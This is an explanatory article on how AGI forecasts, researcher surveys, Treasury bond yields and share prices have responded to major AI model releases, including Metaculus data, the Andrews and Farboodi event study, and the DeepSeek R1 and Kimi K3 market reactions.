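| Spring 2022 | – | mid-2057 | PaLM, April 2022 | The Decoder |
| March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 | ChatGPT, November 2022; GPT-4, March 2023 | Chris_Leong |
| 22 December 2024 | – | January 2032 | o1, released in full in December 2024 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Metaculus |
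| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | GPT-5 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | November 2030 | – | Metaculus |

The last row is uncertain because another copy of the same list, from the summer of 2026, gives August 2028 and October 2032 instead. Both copies probably predate GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show how forecasters responded to it.

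The big fall in the median forecast came between early 2022 and the spring of 2023, a period that included PaLM (Google's largest language model at the time), ChatGPT and GPT-4. Readers of Chris_Leong's post tried to work out when it began. The writer gwern thought the median had drifted later throughout 2021 and then turned around in December, before PaLM and several other impressive systems of 2022 came out. Another reader, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, and thought they fitted a single steep revision in early 2022 about as well as a long decline. If gwern is right about the month, PaLM can't have started the fall, though it may have added to it.

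GPT-3 doesn't seem to have had much immediate effect on forecasts. The harder question opened three months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, and its median moved later over the following year. The median also changed little in the 21 months after GPT-4. It was January 2032 at the end of that period, even though OpenAI had released o1, the model that popularised long written-out reasoning. The clearest before-and-after comparison is for GPT-5. The median for weak AGI moved earlier by 13 days between 18 July and 31 August 2025.

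Metaculus forecasters can give inconsistent answers to different questions. In March 2023, the site's median time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 42.6 months, as a commenter on the same post pointed out. But the median dates for its two AGI questions were about eight years apart, and a superintelligent system should be able to do everything the harder question requires. Forecasters probably answered each question without checking the others, which is another reason not to read much into small changes in one median.

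### Why a median can move later while records fall

Both medians moved later between August and October 2025, although AI models were still setting benchmark records. One cause is that time passes without AGI. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each year from 2026 to 2029, and a 20% chance of arriving later. The median is the middle of 2028. If 2026 ends without AGI, the forecaster drops that year and scales up the rest, so each year from 2027 to 2029 gets 25%. The median moves to the end of 2028, even though the forecaster has learned only that AGI didn't arrive in 2026.

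In this example, the passing of a year moves the median by six months. On Metaculus, the median for general AGI moved by 11 months in 12 weeks, so most of that change must have had causes other than the passing of time.

A new record also has to beat forecasters' expectations to justify more optimism. Someone who expected a score of 80% and sees 70% should become less optimistic, even if 70% is the best score ever. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks well-known forecasters' published dates, found that several moved their dates later during 2025, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone it tracks who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

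The criteria matter too, because a system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever test is passed last. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the score required for weak AGI, but this didn't help it to play Montezuma's Revenge. Better programming scores are likewise weak evidence that a system can assemble a model car. Companies have no commercial reason to run some of these tests, so a system may be able to pass them long before anyone announces that it has.

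Finally, the number of people forecasting general AI rose from 1,437 in December 2024 to 1,741 in August 2025. If the newcomers held different views from the start, the median could have moved without anyone changing their mind.

### What surveys of researchers can show

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about the future of their field. It invites people who recently published at leading conferences and combines their answers into one estimate. The table gives the years by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of two events. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

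| Survey dates | Respondents | Machines outperform humans at every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first survey began less than two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Over the next six years, the Transformer, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 came out, and researchers' forecast for when AI would outperform humans at every task moved by one year. Over the following 15 months or so, it moved 13 years earlier.

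The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in those months are the obvious explanation, but the same months also brought competing chatbots from other companies, open-weight models that researchers could study themselves, and a loud public argument about the dangers of AI. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents what had changed their minds. It also couldn't follow the same people from one survey to the next, and in 2023 it invited authors from more conferences than before, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

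Asking the same people twice would remove that last problem. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and matched 49 of them to their answers from 2016. Their study, *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a forecast of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, and researchers contacted for the first time held views similar to those in the earlier survey. This is decent evidence that opinion was stable in those years, but with only 49 people matched, random variation could easily hide a modest change. Even if everyone had been matched, three years of releases separated the two surveys, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of one system. Measuring that would require surveying the same large group just before and just after a launch, then comparing the change in their answers with changes over weeks without a major launch.

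The wording of the question had a larger effect than anything that happened between surveys. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. That gap is more than five times the shift that people attribute to ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues' figures can show which way opinion moved when the question stayed the same, but 2047 is not a reliable estimate of when AI will be able to do every task.

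### Forecasters who gave their reasons

Forecasters who explain their revisions give better evidence of why they changed their minds. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published a revised forecast of when AI would be able to do all AI research and development without human help. He cut the chance of this happening by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

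He thought research would speed up substantially once AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Time horizons would have to double every 96 days to reach that point by the start of 2028, and he gave this only about a 25% chance. He expected it to take well over another year to automate all research engineering, and then between three and 18 months to automate everything else. He concluded that this left too little time before 2029. He cut the 2033 figure much less because steady progress in 2025 also made him more confident that the trend would continue.

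When a reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, he replied on Redwood Research's blog that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release was just his occasion for writing. He had begun the year thinking that very fast progress was plausible, and eight months had passed without it. His revision looks like a reaction to a disappointing landmark, but matching it to the nearest release would give the wrong cause.

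One of his assumptions was that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years. So far they have doubled faster, about every 110 days according to METR's November 2026 figure.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and now also Alphabet's chief scientist, moved the other way. In January 2026, he said AGI was five to ten years away. He defines AGI as AI with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including the creativity to invent a new theory of physics. About four months later, he expected it around "2030 plus or minus a year". In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compares the two remarks and prefers the first. In October, Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI was two to three years away, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

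The October profile compared this with an earlier estimate of three to five years, but the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Part of such a change can also come from time passing. Someone who said "three to five years" in May and still expected the same dates in October would then have said roughly "two and a half to four and a half." That doesn't explain the whole revision, since the far end of his range moved about a year and a half earlier.

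His reasons are less clear than Greenblatt's. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) links the new date to progress with AI agents, but that link is the outlet's reading of interviews he gave months earlier. In one of them, he said he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention. He also has a large stake in how the public sees Google's research. A remark to a journalist is therefore weaker evidence of a changed belief than a list of probabilities with reasons.

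One system helped change a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It led him to cut the 80% time horizon he thought AI would need to reach this point from three years to one. His three other reasons were METR's new task set, the results of several other models and a shorter estimated doubling time.

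A much bigger revision followed on 10 November 2026, five days after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The revision had little to do with any public release. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's report the biggest single reason for their change. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers in the world. Eli Lifland's previous median was about 2030.

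The size of the change follows from how surprised they were. They translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, and even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Under Bayes' rule, a result this unexpected should move a forecast a long way if it is right, but there is real doubt about this one. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical one, and a value near the bottom of that range would have surprised them far less.

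Some of the supporting evidence is also weak. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), but these figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls. Outsiders couldn't test the models behind the speed-up because they were still unreleased. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling for far more, and better, concrete evidence.

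### When is a change of mind rational?

Probability theory gives two checks on whether a forecast changes too much or too little. Both apply to the probability of a fixed event, such as "AGI by the end of 2030".

The first is that a person's expected future belief must equal their present belief:

average of possible new beliefs, weighted by their chances = current belief

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance but is sure they will say 50% after the next big launch should already say 50%. Forecasts can still change, but the chance of moving up multiplied by the size of that move has to equal the chance of moving down multiplied by the size of that move.

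The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin added the second check in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in belief and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the probability. It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the answer is certain. For a rational forecaster:

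expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

Someone who learns a lot should on average end up more certain. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, so their uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A company is about to release a model that has a 25% chance of passing a difficult test. If the model passes, the forecaster will move to 60%, and if it fails, to 20%.

| Result | Chance | New belief | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
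|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes | 25% | 60% | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.24 |
| The model fails | 75% | 20% | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Weighted average | | 30% | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The average new belief is still 30%, and uncertainty falls on average from 0.21 to 0.18, which matches the expected movement of 0.03. The forecaster will usually lower their estimate slightly and occasionally raise it a lot. News coverage would make this look like a series of sudden jumps upward, since the small decreases after failed tests attract no attention.

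If the model passes, uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.24, so one revision can't show that a forecaster is irrational. The check works only on averages over many revisions or many questions. A forecaster at 30% should expect a total movement of 0.21 by the time the answer is known. One who goes from 30% to 50% and back twice, over four launches, has already moved 0.16 and is no more certain than at the start. One such sequence could be bad luck, but repeated ones suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news.

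The swings in Metaculus's AGI forecasts are smaller than they look when measured as changes in the probability of AGI by a fixed date. In December 2024, the site's forecasters put a 50% chance on general AGI by January 2032. Linear interpolation between the published quartiles suggests that this chance was about 56% in February 2025 and 47% in August. The median moved almost two years earlier and then more than two years later, but the squared changes in probability add up to only about 0.01. When a distribution is spread over decades, a small change in probability shifts the median a long way.

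A median date can drift predictably, and so fail the first check, even when the forecaster is updating rationally. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060. The median is 2030. If the forecaster is about to learn which date is right, the median has a 60% chance of staying at 2030 and a 40% chance of jumping to 2060, so its expected future value is 2042, 12 years later than the current median. The mean date passes the check because it is already 2042.

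Extrapolating the drift in forecasts is still a poor way to predict AGI. In a comment on Chris_Leong's post, Gabe M fitted a line to the Metaculus medians and found them falling by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that trend had continued, the predicted date of AGI would have met the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only data from 2022 onwards, the two would have met on 31 October 2023, but both dates passed without AGI.

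Zvi Mowshowitz in effect used the first check against the revisions of November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agrees with their direction but asks what people had expected METR to find at Anthropic. The company had already published claims about how much AI was speeding up its work, so he argues that much of the change should have come months earlier. This criticism is fair to anyone who believed Anthropic, but less fair to someone who distrusted a developer's account of its own progress and waited for outsiders to examine it.

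### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

In the field's first decades, AI forecasters earned a reputation for promising too much too soon. In 1958, for example, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 29 years longer than that. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016) that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate how extreme it was. When Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, their median estimate for adult-level machine intelligence was 50 years.

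Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as likely in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he studied came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer had approached in 2011 and 2012. There are therefore far fewer independent failures than one would expect from the number of quotable predictions.

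Forecasts of specific milestones are easier to check. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers when AI would manage a list of narrow tasks, and Patrick Levermore scored their answers in early 2023. By his judgement, the researchers had expected nine of the milestones by then and ten had happened, though not always the same ones. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, where zero is perfect. The researchers got 0.21, while answering 50% to everything would have got 0.25. They had judged the overall pace well but were only slightly better than chance at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Shifting all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse.

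Metaculus has a mixed record on milestones too. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, a 2022 essay on the Metaculus site, compares the community's forecasts with events in nine fields. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional at the strategy game StarCraft in January 2019, when forecasters thought this was still six months away. Before the contest that settled the question, they had thought it was 18 months away. AI also learned to write code sooner than they expected. It was slower than they expected at the video game Montezuma's Revenge, running two and a half years behind their predicted date for one version of the challenge. The essay counts protein folding as no surprise, but only because Metaculus asked about it after AlphaFold had made success look likely. By its own account, the essay set no threshold for "surprise" in advance.

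More recent forecasts of benchmark results have tended to be too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other kinds of questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025.

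The institute found the same tendency in a survey from November and December 2025, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. When the institute published the findings in 2026, it reported that benchmark results had already outpaced most panellists' near-term forecasts, and it concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

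People with a strong interest in AI avoided this mistake in another survey, which asked them to forecast what would happen during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast was close on benchmarks related to AI research. They did worse on wider effects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public issue. Their forecasts of when OpenAI would assign higher risk levels to its models were mixed.

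| Forecast | Type | Error |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft win over a professional (before 2019) | Milestone | Up to 18 months too late |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Milestone | At least 2.5 years too early |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold (2022) | Benchmark | 5 years too late (experts), 10 (superforecasters) |
| AI research benchmarks for 2025 | Benchmark | About right |
| AI revenue in 2025 | Wider effect | Too low |
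| Public prominence of AI in 2025 | Wider effect | Too high |

We can't tell whose date for AGI to trust from how well they forecast benchmarks. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. Two such people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much AI with those scores will change the world. The AI Futures Project points out that the respondents had a median of 2030 for human-level AI and were about right on benchmarks. This is only weak support for 2030, because those who expected human-level AI later forecast benchmarks about equally well.

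Naam compares benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google. He thinks popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, but he also calls many of the forecasters' past predictions "stunningly accurate". Both claims can be true if the accurate predictions were mostly about test scores.

Forecasts of AGI have no accuracy record yet, and some will never have one because they don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next 12 months, and he scores them the following year. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that Benaich judged two of last year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. Benaich requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but the last item on his new list is just "AGI 2027", with no definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel defined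 AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms top professionals in non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, and its median date was 2050. The 23-year gap between the two forecasts partly reflects different views of AI progress and partly different meanings of AGI, but nobody can say how much each contributes because Benaich hasn't said what would count as AGI.

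## Do investors change their beliefs when new models are released?

Investors risk money on their expectations about AI but rarely state them as dates or probabilities, so researchers have to infer them from prices. One way is an event study, which compares price changes around specific events with price changes around other dates. The most detailed event study on AI uses US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI companies.

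### Why bond yields might reflect beliefs about AI

A bond's yield is the annual return from buying the bond at today's price and holding it until the borrower repays. When buyers bid up the price, the yield falls. The real interest rate is the return after inflation. Besides ordinary bonds, the US Treasury sells TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so TIPS yields are a fairly direct measure of real rates.

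A simple economic model links real rates to beliefs about the future:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + d + γ × g − u

Here d is the annual chance of an event that would make bonds worthless, g is the expected annual growth of consumption, and u is the effect of uncertainty about that growth. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by two points.

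People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. People who fear extinction, or hope for a world so abundant that money has no use, also have less reason to save. But people who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs may save more as a precaution.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to test forecasts of early AGI. Because real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over the life of those loans or investors were badly underestimating it. Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the argument that safe and dangerous AI should both raise real rates.

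The level of yields is hard to interpret because many things besides expectations about AI affect it. By September 2026, long-term Treasury yields had reached multiyear highs, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Investors may have come to expect fast growth, but AI companies were also borrowing enormous sums. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes part of that year's rise to the new bonds, which compete with Treasuries for buyers. MSCI thinks this effect has limits because the AI companies' bonds have started to look riskier and less like Treasuries. Changes in yields over the few weeks around a release are easier to connect to AI, if other news averages out.

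### Yields around 30 releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) studies major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, chosen because their models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard most consistently. It covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

On average, Treasury yields fell around the release dates of new models. At some maturities (the time until the borrower repays), they fell by more than ten basis points, or 0.1 percentage points, and the drop lasted about six weeks after the release. That is a large move for such a heavily traded market.

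Yields typically began to fall 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before a release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders see models early. METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. Yields usually began to fall earlier than that, so early access probably explains only part of the pattern.

The main analysis uses windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release. Many windows overlap, so the study estimates the usual change in yields for each day before or after a release and adds these changes together when a date falls in several windows.

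The researchers then checked whether chance could produce falls this large. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random trading days from the same years and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. This assumes that release dates are random within each year, which would be wrong if laboratories time their releases in response to one another. A second test avoids that assumption by keeping the dates fixed and shifting the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs data from long after each release, so it leaves out the last eight dates.

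A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases have no effect on yields and the test's assumptions hold. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Because the study examines bonds of many maturities, some results could fall below 0.05 by chance. The p-values below include a correction for this.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
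|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which AGI forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which AGI forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05. The correction also doesn't account for the choice between two windows. The paper suggests doubling the smaller p-value to account for this, which raises it from 0.039 to 0.078. The evidence that yields fall around releases in general is therefore only suggestive.

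### Sorting releases with Metaculus

A disappointing release should affect investors differently from an impressive one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore sorted the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The fall in yields occurred mostly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. For those releases, the p-value after doubling is still 0.014 in the random-date test, but 0.060 in the shifted-yield test.

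A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A better check is whether larger shifts toward an earlier forecast came with larger drops in yields. Over the 15-day windows they did, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasuries (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly) and a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all maturities. Over the 30-day windows, the correlation for the same bonds was only 0.17 and the corrected p-value across all maturities was 0.441.

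The sorting is rough because the Metaculus median also moves for reasons unrelated to any release, so some of the 13 "slower" releases may not have disappointed anyone. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 were also good news, but less good than the others, which could explain why yields didn't rise around them.

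The fall around the 17 releases holds up fairly well when the researchers change the analysis. It stays similar when they leave out any one date. This matters because GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which also moved bond markets. But the fall is no longer statistically significant when they leave out certain combinations of two or three dates. At long maturities, it remains after controls for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and after comparisons with Federal Reserve meetings and Treasury auctions.

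### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

In the simple model, rapid AI progress should raise yields, so it is puzzling that they fell. If the model is taken literally, each release lowered investors' forecast of annual growth by about 0.049 percentage points, their estimate of the annual chance of catastrophe or limitless abundance by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts. Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, but there was little sign of this in how the fall varied with maturity.

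These figures are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. They imply that either expected annual growth fell by 1.47 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme event fell by 2.93 points. A probability can't go below zero, so unless other news kept raising it between releases, investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.93% a year. That is about one in four per decade, and few investors in 2022 talked as if the chance were that high.

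The data also suggest that changes in the probability of extreme events don't fully explain the price movements. Such an event would make both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS worthless, so a change in its probability should affect their prices in the same proportion. But at long maturities, ordinary Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

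Yields could also fall for other reasons even as expected growth rises. If AI enriches people who own shares, while people who hold safe bonds lose wages, the bondholders may save more and push yields down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), makes different assumptions and finds that rates rise if people save heavily now to own a larger share of the AI systems that replace workers. In a related argument, the economist Ricardo Caballero proposes that AI lowers rates by making rich households richer, because they save much of what they gain.

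Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that AI makes government debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* explains their argument with official budget estimates. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the US government loses $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving more money to repay bondholders. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, though a note at the end of the article puts the figure at 101. Using the lower estimate, yields would fall by ten basis points if investors expected only about 0.014 percentage points of extra growth.

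This explanation is attractive because it requires only a small change in belief. But if investors thought a US default had become less likely, the cost of insuring against one should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance. The article also acknowledges that Congress could use the extra revenue for tax cuts.

People have therefore drawn conflicting conclusions from the same yields. *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net about an earlier version of the study, reported that bond markets seemed "unconvinced" that AI would transform the economy. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility seriously, because otherwise AI releases shouldn't affect Treasuries. Their conclusion is reasonable if the releases caused yields to fall, but it leaves open whether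 investors expect AI to make people richer.

### The limits of 30 overlapping events

Adding more releases to the sample would help only to a limited extent, because laboratories now release models so often that few days without a nearby release are left for comparison. The sample has 16 release dates in 2025. With windows of 30 trading days on each side of a release, the average trading day that year falls within about four windows. Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 all came out within ten days in February, and GPT-5 followed Claude Opus 4.1 by two days in August. The study can't show which of these releases moved yields. It can only estimate an average effect, and that estimate depends on the assumption that the releases in each group had similar effects that add up.

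It also can't rule out that something else that lowers yields happened to cluster around the same dates. Share prices provide little further evidence, because the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more around either group of releases than around random dates.

### Open-weight models and the opposite result

Almost all the models in the main sample were closed, meaning their developers kept the weights private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases up to August 2025. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. For the two groups combined, the effect was close to zero.

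The difference between the groups is stronger evidence than the rise around open releases. It had p-values below 0.01, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the rise. When Björkegren used medians instead of averages, most of the rise was within the range that random dates produced.

The difference between open and closed models makes it harder to treat the fall in yields as a response to AI progress in general, because both use much the same technology. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead many more firms to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would push rates up. Investors may also expect different groups to profit from each kind of model. Or the difference may have nothing to do with AI, if open and closed models happened to come out under different bond market conditions.

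He also found no meaningful difference between releases after which the Metaculus date moved earlier and those after which it moved later. The two studies can be partly reconciled because his comparison mixed open and closed models, whose effects would cancel. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around the releases classed as good news based on Metaculus forecasts, but the evidence was weaker.

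### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Average reactions across releases can hide what investors learned from a particular one. Two Chinese models caused, or at least coincided with, market reactions strong enough to study individually. DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it also presented as an open model, on 16 July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices around the two releases.

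| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The overall falls were almost identical, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025, the biggest losses were at companies that supply computing power. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, but DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending only $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, to train the model on which R1 was built. Investors reasoned that if such a good model could be that cheap, the world might need fewer advanced chips.

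Investors took a week to react to the release of R1. DeepSeek had already published the cost figure on 27 December 2024, in its report on the underlying model, but the figure alone evidently didn't move share prices. It became important once R1 was released and people could see what could be built on such a cheap model. Prices fell after early usage figures and outside analyses had spread. Analysts later questioned DeepSeek's account of its costs, so investors may have reacted to a claim that was partly wrong.

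Public attention to DeepSeek was intense but brief. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted mentions of five families of AI models by members of 17 communities on the social network Bluesky. Mentions of DeepSeek reached the highest peak of the five between January 2025 and August 2026, then fell to a low level and stayed there. The communities were mostly academic and AI-related, so they don't represent the general public. Some of the posts may have been about the fall in Nvidia's shares rather than the model.

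Share prices reacted almost at once to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used unusually many tokens, so running the Artificial Analysis benchmarks cost only 29% less than with Sol and 3.8 times as much as with Grok 4.5. Investors therefore learned less about the cost of making AI than about competition, because one more company could now sell a model close to the best. The new competition was worst for Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model, and for MiniMax. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have other large businesses, hardly moved. K3's price list and first independent scores were available within about a day, which may help explain why share prices reacted so quickly.

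Taboga warns that none of these figures isolates the effect of a model. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip makers while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. He chose the dates to match what market commentators said afterwards, so the contrast between a delayed and an immediate reaction partly depends on their accounts.

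Investors seem to have concluded from R1 that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips, which did not hold up well. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the period ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. Cheaper AI seems to have led people to use much more of it, and newer models also use more tokens per task. Investors may still have been right that AI was getting cheaper to make.

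## Do landmark systems change what researchers work on?

Researchers respond to landmark systems by changing what they work on. After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, many more of them began to use neural networks. Much of this shift, which is often credited to AlexNet, might have happened without it, because the graphics chips and large dataset it depended on also made neural networks more useful to everyone else.

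One way to separate the two explanations is to compare two fields that had similar chips and data but paid different amounts of attention to the landmark:

effect of the landmark ≈ change in the attentive field − change in the other field

Suppose neural networks rise from 5% to 30% of papers in a field that followed a landmark system closely, and from 5% to 20% in a field that paid it less attention. Cheaper computing could explain the 15 percentage points that both fields gained, which leaves 10 points to attribute to the landmark. This estimate assumes that the two fields would otherwise have changed at the same rate. It is also too low if news of the landmark reached the second field, as usually happens in AI.

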